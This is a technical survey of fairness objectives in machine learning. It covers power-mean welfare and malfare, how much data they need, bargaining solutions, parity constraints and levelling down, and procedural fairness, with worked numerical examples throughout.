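M(ℓ; w) = (w₁ℓ₁ᵖ + … + wₙℓₙᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1,

where ℓᵢ is group i's expected loss. At p = 1, minimising malfare is ordinary training on weighted average loss. As p grows, malfare approaches the highest group loss, which is the objective of minimax training.

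Maximising the welfare of negated losses works only for the sum and the minimum, since other power means need non-negative entries. Even when the losses are bounded, adding a constant β to make the entries positive creates a different problem, because the choice of β affects which model wins. Suppose two models have these losses on two groups:

- Model X: 0.1 and 0.5.
- Model Y: 0.35 and 0.35.

The harmonic mean of utilities ranks Y above X if utility is 1 minus the loss (0.65 against 0.643), but X above Y if utility is 2 minus the loss (1.676 against 1.65). As β, the constant from which the loss is subtracted, grows, every power mean comes to rank models by average loss, without concern for equality. Malfare needs no such constant. At p = 2 it is 0.361 for X and 0.35 for Y, so Y ranks higher because lower malfare is better.

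A nonlinear conversion from loss to utility could preserve malfare's ranking of the groups' expected losses. But averaging converted losses is not the same as converting the average loss, so the usual practice of averaging over examples would give biased estimates.

Cousins trained a linear classifier to predict whether people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000 a year, minimising malfare over five racial groups with p ranging from 1 to 32. At p = 1 the classifier performed poorly for small and traditionally marginalised groups. Raising p first helped the Black group, which makes up 9.6% of the data, and later the Native American group, which makes up 1%. Training losses for the white and Asian groups generally rose. Overfitting also increased with p, because high values make the model depend heavily on groups with only a few hundred people.

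### How much data each objective needs

Cousins formalises this statistical problem with fair-PAC learning, an extension of Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A fair-PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a model whose malfare is within ε of the lowest achievable by any model of the chosen type. The amount of data it needs may depend on ε, δ, the number of groups and the complexity of the models, but not on the distribution of the data or on which malfare function the designer picks.

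Malfare meets this standard under broad conditions, because an error in the estimated group losses never produces a larger error in malfare. For a fixed model, losses between 0 and 1, and m examples from each of g groups, the error in malfare is at most

√(ln(2g/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten groups, about 1,200 examples per group are enough to estimate malfare to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the value of p.

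Welfare can be much harder to estimate. Suppose one group always has utility 1, and each example from another group has utility 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. If the groups have equal weights, the geometric mean of their expected utilities is √q. When q is just above 1%, welfare is just above 0.1, but a small sample from the second group may contain only zeros, making the estimated welfare 0. It takes about 300 examples from that group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one nonzero utility. If the group's weight is 0.1 instead, welfare is q^0.1, which exceeds 0.1 when q is just over one in ten billion. The number of examples needed then rises to about 30 billion. A group can have this problem without being smaller than the others, since ten groups of equal size each have a weight of 0.1.

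Cousins (2023) extends the analysis to every p up to 1 by measuring how fast welfare can change when utilities change slightly. With ten equal groups and one utility near zero, welfare can change up to 10 times as fast as that utility at p = −1 and up to ten billion times as fast at p = −0.1. For p between 0 and 1, estimating welfare to within ε may require estimating utilities to within roughly ε^(1/p), so the amount of data needed grows as 1/ε⁴ at p = ½ and 1/ε²⁰ at p = 0.1. If the designer keeps p a fixed distance from 0 and no group's weight is negligible, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. In a simulation with 100 samples from each of two groups, whose true mean utilities were 0.999 and 0.001, welfare estimates varied widely near p = 0 and much less farther from it.

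An objective that requires more data can still be the right one. Someone who thinks that leaving a group with nothing is the worst possible outcome has a reason to collect more data, but no reason to stop caring about that outcome. Switching to malfare to save data would also change how the designer trades one group's interests against another's. Still, an objective that nobody can estimate may fail the people it is meant to protect. Cousins warns that models can overfit to disadvantaged groups in training and then perform badly for them in use. The bounds also describe the worst case. If every available policy gives every group a reasonable minimum, welfare with p near 0 is much easier to estimate.

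### Portfolios of policies

The choice of p can be postponed until the available policies are known. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) compute a small portfolio of policies in which, for every p up to 1, at least one policy achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare. In the running example, policy B alone is enough for α = 0.88. It achieves 91% of the best mean and 89% of the best minimum, and at every p in between it achieves at least the lower of these two percentages of the best possible welfare.

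For N parties, their algorithm works as follows.

1. Find the best policy at p₀ = −ln N/ln(1/α). At this value, the power mean is at most 1/α times the minimum, so the policy is good enough for every lower p as well.
2. Search by repeated halving for a higher value b at which the current policy's welfare at its own p is still at least α times the best welfare at b. A power mean never falls as p rises, so the current policy is good enough for every value up to b.
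3. Add the best policy at b and repeat, stopping when the portfolio covers p = 1.

The portfolio's size is at most of order ln κ/ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The bound does not depend on the number of parties, and it holds whether the designer averages returns before or after applying the power mean. It requires every reward to be positive, so it excludes the cases with zero rewards where the axioms conflict most sharply.

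Kim and colleagues applied the method to a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India. The programme sends women weekly automated voice messages, and health workers can also call a limited number of them. Different reward functions prioritise different social groups. With α = 0.6, the algorithm produced three policies that distribute the benefits differently across age and education brackets, so staff can compare results without interpreting p.

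The other two tests simulated a taxi serving four routes and the allocation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. In all three, the algorithm chose from a finite set of policies trained in advance. The table shows the lowest fraction of the best welfare that each portfolio achieved over a grid of values of p.

| Task | Policies in portfolio | Algorithm | Best policies for random values of p | Random policies |
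|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The algorithm requires a lot of computation because it must find the best policy at many values of p. Building the seven-policy health portfolio took 69 such searches. A heuristic that needs less computation concentrates on the range of p that the portfolio seems to cover worst, and it reached 0.990 with seven policies.

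On the health task, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best welfare at every p. The choice of policy still matters, because two policies with similar power means can benefit different people. When group weights are equal, a power mean does not depend on which group gets what, but a health worker may have good reasons to care about that.

### Learning p from decisions

Another approach is to infer p from choices people have already made. If an official prefers B to both A and C, p lies between about −4.7 and 0.77. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) examines how many such choices a learner needs. If the weights of the d people affected are known, the number grows only with log d, because p is the only unknown and the comparison between two given utility vectors can change direction only a limited number of times as p varies. If the weights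 are unknown too, the number grows with d log d. When each recorded choice is wrong with probability ρ, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many choices, or four times as many at an error rate of 25%.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from an American non-profit that delivers donated food. Earlier researchers had modelled how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipients, valued sending donations to each of hundreds of organisations. The team used these values as utilities, chose a p and a set of weights, and generated noisy artificial judgements from them. Their algorithm tried many values of p and fitted the weights for each. With more data and less noise, the fitted weights came closer to the true ones. The fitted p also approached the true value of 2.72 when the algorithm was given welfare scores. It varied more when the algorithm was given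 only comparisons and the true value was −1.62, perhaps because changes in a negative p have less effect on the predicted choices.

The artificial judgements came from a power mean, so these tests do not show whether any real official follows one. The method also takes the utilities as given, although in practice they are estimates. And a learned p describes what a decision maker has valued, which may not be what they should value. For example, a p of 2.72, like any p above 1, favours inequality and violates the transfer principle.

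A designer can instead ask the people affected. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe let each person state how much they dislike having less than others and how much they dislike having more. The system subtracts these penalties from each person's utility and maximises the sum. In the running example, suppose each user's penalty is 0.1 per unit when behind and 0.05 per unit when ahead. A then scores 11 − 0.15 × 9 = 9.65 and B scores 10 − 0.15 × 2 = 9.7, so B wins. For two users with the same attitudes, this rule is a form of generalised Gini welfare, so letting people choose the objective can produce one outside the power-mean family. Shirali and colleagues prove that the proportional loss in total utility grows at most linearly with people's aversion to inequality and does not depend on the number of people, but the loss to a single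 person can grow with the number of participants.

### Consensus statements

The value of p matters only if the available options trade one party's utility against another's. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with a language model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked small groups of people in the UK to write their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 16 candidate statements meant to win the whole group's agreement. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each statement. The system combined the predictions for each statement using a power mean and chose the statement with the highest score.

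Choosing in this way increased agreement. On questions that divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the system's statement in 40.8% of cases when it maximised the mean, compared with 31.9% when it did not rank candidates. But the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues compared the mean, the product and the minimum, and none of them led to statements that scored highest on the measure it maximised. The only difference larger than chance was that maximising the mean produced higher minimum agreement than maximising the minimum did.

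Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen for their average appeal already satisfied the strongest dissenters better, which left little for the other rules to improve. Errors in the predicted agreement could also have hidden a real difference between the rules. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems that choose among options with sharper trade-offs, such as policies A, B and C.

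## The case against judging fairness by a welfare function

The sum, the product, leximin, generalised Gini welfare and the power means weigh utilities differently, but they all make the goodness of an outcome depend only on the utilities people get from it. Amartya Sen called this assumption welfarism. Critics argue that a system can be unfair in ways that a utility vector does not record. It may violate someone's rights, make more mistakes about one group than another, give people reason to envy each other, or leave some people without a say.

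### Rights and Pareto efficiency

One of Sen's examples compares three situations. In the first, one person is hungry and another has plenty to eat, and their utilities are (4, 10). In the second, the well-fed person has had to give the hungry one some food, and the utilities are (7, 8). In the third, nobody shares any food, but the hungry person is a sadist and gets to torture the other, and the utilities are again (7, 8). Every welfare function gives the second and third situations the same score, and the sum, the product and the minimum all rank the third above the first. Anyone who thinks the torture is worse than the sharing is relying on information that is not in the utility vector.

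Sen proved in 1970 that even a very limited right can conflict with Pareto efficiency. His condition of minimal liberty requires that at least two people each decide how society ranks one pair of options, such as two outcomes that differ only in what that person reads. Any rule that satisfies both minimal liberty and weak Pareto efficiency for every set of preferences will sometimes rank the options in a cycle.

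The standard example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it than see it go unread. These utilities fit their preferences:

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 2 | 3 |
| Lewd reads it | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody reads it | 3 | 1 |

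Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it, and that choice is Prude's business, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so by the same reasoning Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both people prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so Pareto efficiency requires that ranking too, and the three rankings form a cycle. Maximizing the sum, the product or the minimum of their utilities avoids the cycle, but each selects the outcome in which Prude has to read an unwanted book.

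Robert Nozick replied that rights should remove options before society ranks the rest, rather than enter the ranking themselves. A designer could follow this by never letting the system choose what anyone reads. But if both people then do as they like, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd did not. Allan Gibbard suggested that Prude could give up the right to choose as part of a deal with Lewd. Others would ignore preferences about what other people read, which restores efficiency by changing the utilities.

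### How a parity constraint can hurt both groups

In machine learning, the usual alternative to a welfare function is a parity constraint, which requires some rate to be equal across groups. Demographic parity equalises the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. Equal opportunity equalises that share among people with a favourable true label, such as borrowers who would repay. Equalised odds does so separately for those who would repay and those who would not. Supporters of these constraints argue that an institution owes equally qualified people the same chance, regardless of group. Under a welfare function, a large enough benefit to others can outweigh this obligation.

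Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, examined the effect of tightening a fairness constraint. They used a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between acceptance and rejection, and limited how far people's position relative to the boundary could vary with their group. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who were accepted. Whenever the limit affects the model, tightening it increases the model's loss. Over some ranges this changes no decisions, and at other points someone loses a favourable decision while nobody gains one. A designer who always prefers the stricter setting therefore violates the Pareto principle. On the Adult income data, some strict settings were Pareto-dominated by looser ones.

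This can happen because a parity constraint limits only the gap between groups. The rest of the objective, which minimises errors, determines the level. Suppose a lender sorts 100 applicants from each of two groups into three bands.

| Band | Share who would repay | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 30 | 30 |
| Medium | 70% | 40 | 10 |
| Low | 20% | 30 | 60 |

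The lender cannot use group membership. It minimises total errors, counting both loans to people who would default and refusals of people who would repay. Without a constraint, it accepts the high and medium bands, 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and makes 39 errors. If acceptance rates must be equal, it can lend to everybody, with 93 errors, or only to the high band, with 59. It chooses the high band, and acceptance falls to 30% in both groups. Milder constraints also hurt both groups. If the lender can randomise within bands and the gap may be at most 15 points, it accepts 50% of group 1 and 35% of group 2.

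### Levelling down

Philosophers had long made a similar objection to equality as an ideal. According to the levelling-down objection, making some people worse off and nobody better off is not an improvement in any respect, even if it leaves people more equal. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that parity constraints routinely level down in this way.

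A lender that can use group membership can equalise acceptance rates by refusing 30 more medium-band applicants from group 1, which adds 12 errors, or by accepting 30 low-band applicants from group 2, which adds 18. If it minimises errors, it chooses the refusals and so levels down, cutting group 1's acceptance rate from 70% to 40% while group 2 gains nothing. In practice, as Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, changing the least certain decisions adds the fewest errors, and both groups have some of these. Most methods therefore raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

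Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Flagging more uncertain cases among Black patients helps them, but eventually further flagging would cause too many false alarms. The only way left to close the gap is then to stop flagging some white patients, whose cancers go undetected.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-served group's rate fell. They acknowledge that the fall may have been necessary. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering the average detection rate for every group.

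Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum share of cancers detected. Like minimax training, this gives no reason to harm one group unless doing so helps another. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that this leaves open which quantity needs a minimum.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping equality but adding a condition that rules out levelling down the better-off group. In the lending example, both groups' acceptance rates would then have to be at least 70%. The lender can't meet this condition if it has money for only 110 loans, because equal rates would be 55%, and each extra loan to group 2 would mean one fewer for group 1. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that scarcity makes unavoidable from those that a fairness method itself causes.

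### Replies from defenders of parity

The objection assumes that acceptance rates measure how well off people are. Suppose a borrower gains 1 from a loan they repay and loses 3 from a loan they default on. Medium-band applicants then lose 0.2 on average, so the lender that stopped accepting them made both groups better off. However, mismeasured utilities can also undermine parity. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that a constraint based on the wrong utilities can harm the disadvantaged group. In their model, the constraint helps that group whenever the assumed and real utilities agree on which group is disadvantaged. Sen raised a deeper problem with measuring utility, which is that people who have long been deprived often learn to want little and so may seem satisfied.

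Past injustice can distort the data as well. If banks used to refuse members of group 2, many of the group's reliable borrowers may be in the low band only because they have no credit history, and a higher acceptance rate for the group would correct the mistake. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues from Rawls's principles that if opportunities were truly equal, acceptance rates should be equal, at least among people who are alike in relevant respects. A welfarist can answer that the lender should correct its estimates instead of imposing parity, but the lender may not have the data to do so.

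Equality may also matter because it affects people's standing in society. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld a decision by Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the closure reinforced their separation. Benton County, Oregon, by contrast, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss both cases and accept that levelling down can sometimes serve equality, but they consider it inappropriate in cancer screening, where detecting one patient's cancer takes nothing from another. The two cases also count against welfarism, because everyone lost a benefit in both, and the moral difference between them lay in what each decision expressed.

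### Envy-free and equitable classifiers

An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's outcome, and equitable if everyone gets the same utility from their own. Suppose one person wants only A and another wants only B. If both receive B, neither envies the other, but their utilities are unequal. Equitability depends only on the utility vector, while envy-freeness also depends on how much each person would value the others' outcomes.

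Both standards are very strict when applied to individuals. If everyone wants a loan equally, a lender that doesn't randomise must accept everybody or nobody to meet either one. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah therefore define versions for groups in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*. A classifier is group envy-free if the members of each group get at least as much utility, on average, from their own outcomes as they would from the other group's. It is group equitable if the two groups' average utilities are equal. When acceptance is worth 1 to everyone and refusal 0, both group standards reduce to demographic parity, or to equal opportunity if they are applied only to people who would repay.

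Under earlier definitions, models were fair if neither group would prefer the model used for the other. A lender could meet that standard by rejecting everyone in the first group, accepting everyone in the second, and building the second group's model so that it would also reject anyone from the first. Hossain and colleagues rule this out by comparing the outcomes people actually receive.

Neither envy-freeness nor equitability guarantees Pareto efficiency, since refusing every loan satisfies both. They are easier to reconcile with efficiency when outcomes are not scarce. If everyone sees the advertisement they like best, nobody envies anyone and no user could do better. Equitability can still fail, because one person may value their favourite at 1 and another at only 0.6, and equalising these values could require showing the first person something worse. For indivisible goods, maximising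 the product of utilities gives an allocation that is both efficient and envy-free up to one good.

Fairness may also increase the institution's loss. Hossain and colleagues construct cases in which imposing either group standard raises the average loss from 0 to one half. In their simulations with five advertisements and four groups, the increase was more moderate. Compared with minimising loss alone, adding a penalty for group envy reduced that envy by about half or more, and adding a penalty for unequal average utilities reduced those differences by about 30% or more.

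### An equal share of the decision

People can also care about how a decision was made. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, retell the story of a woman who won a traffic case but left court angry because the judge had never heard her evidence. They propose giving each party an equal share in making the decision.

Their setting is a multi-armed bandit in which each of K arms gives a reward to all N agents, and a policy picks arm k with probability pₖ. It is procedurally fair if there are non-negative shares yᵢₖ that meet three conditions:

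- Each agent i controls an equal share of the probability: yᵢ₁ + … + yᵢ_K = 1/N.
- Agents put their shares only on their favourite arms, so yᵢₖ = 0 unless arm k has agent i's highest mean reward.
- The shares add up to the policy: y₁ₖ + … + y_Nₖ = pₖ for every arm.

An agent's decision share is the total probability that a policy assigns to the agent's favourite arms. Caiata and colleagues prove that maximising the product of the decision shares always gives a procedurally fair policy. Under this policy, no coalition could use its proportional part of the probability to raise one member's decision share without lowering another's. Every agent also gets at least 1/N of its highest possible expected utility, as it would if the system maximised the product of utilities.

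The two products can still lead to very different choices. Suppose the first agent gets 1 from arm 1 and 0.99 from arm 2, while the second gets 0 and 1. Maximising the product of utilities always selects arm 2, which gives the agents 0.99 and 1. If the agents have an equal say, the system picks each arm half the time, and their expected utilities are 0.995 and 0.5. Compared with always selecting arm 2, the first agent gains 0.005, while the total falls from 1.99 to 1.495 and the minimum from 0.99 to 0.5.

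Giving agents an equal say can even leave all of them worse off. Suppose three arms are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.9) to two agents. The policy picks each agent's favourite half the time and never picks the third arm, which is neither agent's favourite. Each agent therefore expects 0.5, although the third arm would give both 0.9. Caiata and colleagues accept this inefficiency in exchange for representation and say it is "not a defect".

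The comparison of objectives used 7,776 simulated problems and one problem built from 50 real people's rankings of four options. The table shows how close each policy came to giving everyone an equal say (1 is perfect) and its total utility as a fraction of the maximum.

| Objective | Equal say, simulated | Total utility, simulated | Equal say, real rankings | Total utility, real rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
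| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Product of utilities | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Generalised Gini | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

An equal say therefore reduced total utility by 3% on average in the simulations and by 10% with the real rankings. The simulated rewards were random, so these averages provide little evidence about problems with an attractive compromise that is nobody's favourite. The experiments did not measure minimum utility, but a three-agent example in the paper shows how an equal say can lower it. Two agents get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the third agent gets the reverse. An equal say gives the third agent an expected utility of 1/3, whereas maximin gives everyone 1/2.

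### Whether Pareto efficiency binds

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that any departure from welfarism can conflict with Pareto efficiency. Suppose someone ranks sharing food above torture, although both give two people utilities of (7, 8). Adding a small treat for each person to the torture outcome raises its utilities to (7.01, 8.01). If the ranking is continuous and the treat is small enough, sharing still ranks higher, although both people have more utility under torture. Considerations other than utility can avoid this conflict if they only break ties, but then they carry almost no weight.

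Welfarists take this as a reason to reject such considerations, since acting on them can make everyone worse off. They argue that if people value a fair procedure, that value should be counted in their utilities. In the example with the compromise arm, an equal say would be better for both agents if each valued it at more than 0.4. Critics reply that a right to be heard does not depend on how much someone enjoys being heard. They also question why efficiency should be binding. The torture victim clearly can complain about a change that benefits everyone, and the appeal of efficiency depends on nobody being able to.

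In machine learning, utility vectors usually contain narrow measures such as acceptance rates or rewards, so an outcome that is worse for everyone on those measures may not be worse for them overall. Hu and Chen agree that a utilitarian calculation leaves out some reasons to limit inequality, but warn that enforcing a fairness metric without considering those reasons can hurt people with no benefit.

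Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) make some of these reasons explicit in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* by treating equal decisions and equal outcomes as separate objectives. For example, a training programme can admit two groups on equal terms even though transport problems or caring duties stop more members of one group from finishing. Their method looks for policies where neither kind of fairness can be improved without worsening the other, and seeks a high expected reward among them. Because efficiency here covers fairness as well as reward, a policy can be efficient even if it lowers everyone's reward. A welfarist would accept such a policy only if the added fairness made someone's life better.

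## Whether one party's utility can be compared with another's

Defenders of the sum, leximin and the product disagree about which comparisons between people are meaningful. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people's utilities can be compared and added up. Amartya Sen in 1970 and Kevin Roberts in 1980 made the disagreement more precise by assuming that certain comparisons are meaningful and working out which rules rely only on those.

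### What each rule has to compare

On one approach, a comparison is meaningful if it holds under every legitimate way of writing the utilities down. If only levels are comparable, as d'Aspremont and Gevers assume in deriving leximin, a designer may apply the same increasing function to everyone's utilities. If only gains and losses are comparable, each party's zero point is arbitrary, but all parties share a unit. A rule that relies only on the permitted comparisons must give the same ranking under every legitimate way of writing the utilities.

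In the running example, policies A, B and C give two users utilities of (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5). If we add 100 to the second user's utility under every policy, the sum still selects A, but maximin switches from C to A. If we instead take the square root of both users' original utilities, maximin still selects C, but the sum switches from A to B.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives practical reasons for such requirements. If people had very different levels of utility before a deal, it may be better to judge the deal by what each gained or lost than by their levels afterwards. A planner who does not know what tax everyone will pay may want a ranking that stays the same under any common transformation of utilities. Egalitarian welfare provides such a ranking, unlike the sum of utilities.

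These requirements can leave only one rule. Suppose only gains and losses are comparable. In moving from (8, 2) to (5, 5), the first party loses 3 and the second gains 3, and the same happens in moving from (5, 5) to (2, 8). If (8, 2) ranks above (5, 5), then (5, 5) must rank above (2, 8), so (8, 2) ranks above (2, 8), which violates symmetry. Ranking (8, 2) below (5, 5) leads to the same contradiction, so vectors with equal sums tie, and Pareto efficiency ranks higher sums above lower ones. Mandal and Gan's argument for the product has the same form, with ratios instead of differences.

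The table assumes Pareto efficiency and Arrow's independence condition. Every row except the first also assumes symmetry, the row for levels alone assumes separability, and the rows with fixed zeros assume positive utilities.

| Meaningful comparisons | Permitted changes to the utilities | Surviving rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | A separate zero and unit for each party | Dictatorship by one party |
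| Levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Leximin, or its reverse, which favours the best-off |
| Gains and losses | A separate zero for each party, a shared unit | Sum |
| Percentage changes | A separate unit for each party, fixed zeros | Product |
| Levels, gains and losses | A shared zero and a shared unit | Sum, leximin, generalised Gini and others |
| All of these | A shared unit, fixed zeros | The same rules, plus the product and other power means |

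Ranking outcomes by the product of the parties' utilities avoids dictatorship even when those utilities share no common unit, because each party's utility has a meaningful zero. Nash's bargaining theorem allows the zeros to be shifted too, but only because it measures each party's gain from a fallback, the outcome if no agreement is reached, and the fallback's utility shifts by the same amount as the zero.

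The theorems leave a designer more choice when more kinds of comparison are possible. A designer who can compare only gains and losses has to use the sum, but one who can also compare levels may choose the sum, leximin or generalised Gini welfare, and needs some other reason to prefer one of them. The theorems assume comparability. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) tries to justify a shared unit of utility with an explicit notion of comparability. That notion limits which combinations of utility functions can occur, but the paper proves that d'Aspremont and Gevers's derivation of the sum still holds.

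### Equal shares of the possible gain

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its possible gain, also needs no shared unit. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed it in 1975. If dᵢ is party i's fallback and mᵢ is the most it could get, the two-party solution is the efficient point where

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

In the running example, with a fallback of (0, 0), the system reaches this point by following B with probability 0.73 and A with probability 0.27. The users' expected utilities are then about 7.08 and 3.19, each about 71% of that user's best possible utility (10 and 4.5).

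Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that if the feasible set grows but one party's best possible result stays the same, the other party must not lose. Maximizing the product violates it. Suppose engineers improve policy A so that it gives the second user 3 instead of 1. Maximizing the product then selects the improved A, worth (10, 3), instead of B, worth (6, 4), so improving a policy for the second user lowers their utility from 4 to 3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (7.08, 3.19) to about (7.92, 3.57), and both users gain.

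However, the protection is conditional. If the developer adds a policy worth (30, 0) to the original three, the first user's best possible utility triples to 30, while the second user's stays at 4.5. Both users must still get the same fraction of their best possible utility, so the second user's utility falls from 3.19 to about 2.43.

### Group fairness as a bargaining problem

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the groups served by one predictor as bargainers. Group g's utility is minus its expected loss R_g. Its fallback is R⁰_g, its loss under a simple baseline such as predicting the average for everybody, and its best possible result is R*_g, the lowest loss that any available model gives it. Several training criteria then correspond to bargaining solutions:

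- Minimising the highest loss R_g, as group DRO does, is the Rawlsian solution, or maximin applied to utilities.
- Maximising the lowest gain R⁰_g − R_g is the egalitarian solution.
- Minimising the highest regret R_g − R*_g is the equal-loss solution.
- Maximising the lowest relative improvement, (R⁰_g − R_g)/(R⁰_g − R*_g), is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The next table shows which axioms each of four criteria satisfies for two groups. All four satisfy symmetry, and adding a constant to one group's losses affects none of them. Strong monotonicity means that no group becomes worse off when more models become available.

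| Criterion | Pareto efficiency | Scale invariance | IIA | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | strong | yes | no | yes | no |
| Product of gains | strong | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lowest gain | weak | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Highest regret | strong | no | no | yes | only if each group's best result is unchanged |

Three entries differ from Han and colleagues' table. They list the lowest gain as violating independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but a rule that maximises a fixed function of the gains satisfies it. They also list the highest regret as only weakly efficient and as violating individual monotonicity. With two groups and a convex feasible set, however, minimising the highest regret selects an efficient point where both groups have the same regret. To see that it also satisfies individual monotonicity, suppose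 more models become available, one group's best result stays the same, and the other group ends up worse off. The second group's regret has then risen, and so has the first group's, because the two are equal. But the old model is still available and would have a lower highest regret, so training would not have chosen the new one.

Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that, with more than two groups, no solution satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity together. Han and colleagues therefore weaken the monotonicity axiom and apply leximin to the relative improvements.

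The main example uses 2018 census survey data to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Age can reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the larger of the two groups' regrets produces relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers, so the model predicts white workers' incomes less accurately than the average would. Maximising the smaller of the two relative improvements gives both groups 57%.

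Groups often differ in how much they have to gain. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature, and in 26% of them one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other. The regret criterion favours whichever group has more to gain. In Hawaii, for example, age is more informative about white workers' incomes, so the criterion gives white workers 78% of their possible improvement and non-white workers 24%.

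Whether it is fairer to give each group 57% of its possible improvement depends on whether prediction errors are comparable. If the possible improvement is 10 units for non-white workers and 1 unit for white workers, the relative criterion gives white workers about 1.3 units more than the regret solution does, and non-white workers about 2.5 units less. Both groups' errors are measured on the same income scale, so the usual objection about arbitrary units does not apply. The relative criterion must instead be justified by the claim that each group is entitled to the same share of its possible improvement. Someone who thinks that equal errors do equal harm will prefer the regret solution, unless they separately object to the harm it does to white workers.

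Han and colleagues also prove that the relative criterion leaves no group worse off than the baseline, if the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the best achievable minimum cannot be negative. The egalitarian solution, which maximises the lowest absolute gain, has the same guarantee for the same reason. The guarantee is therefore a reason to prefer the relative criterion to regret, but not to the egalitarian solution.

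The result depends on the baseline predictor. In the running example, raising the first user's fallback from 0 to 5 without changing either user's best possible result moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from (7.08, 3.19) to about (7.9, 2.6). Han and colleagues accept this dependence, saying that a different baseline defines a different bargaining problem. They recommend an interpretable default, such as the average or the majority class, or an existing model that uses fewer features. They advise against a model trained on all groups together because it is already a compromise.

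Relative improvement is also hard to estimate for a group with very little to gain. The denominator is tiny, so small errors in the group's estimated loss cause large errors in the ratio. Han and colleagues' bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples per group, but it is inversely proportional to the possible improvement of the group with the least to gain.

### Tasks with losses in different units

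Arbitrary units are a more serious problem when one model learns several tasks. A vision model might have one loss for errors in depth and another for mislabelled pixels, and nobody knows how many mislabelled pixels are as bad as a one-metre error in depth. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) introduced Nash-MTL, a method that applies Nash's bargaining solution to each training step.

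1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each task's loss. Changing the model's parameters by −v, for a small vector v, reduces task i's loss by about gᵢ·v.
2. Treat these reductions as the tasks' utilities, with no change as the fallback and all steps up to a fixed length as the feasible set.
3. Choose the step with the largest product of utilities.

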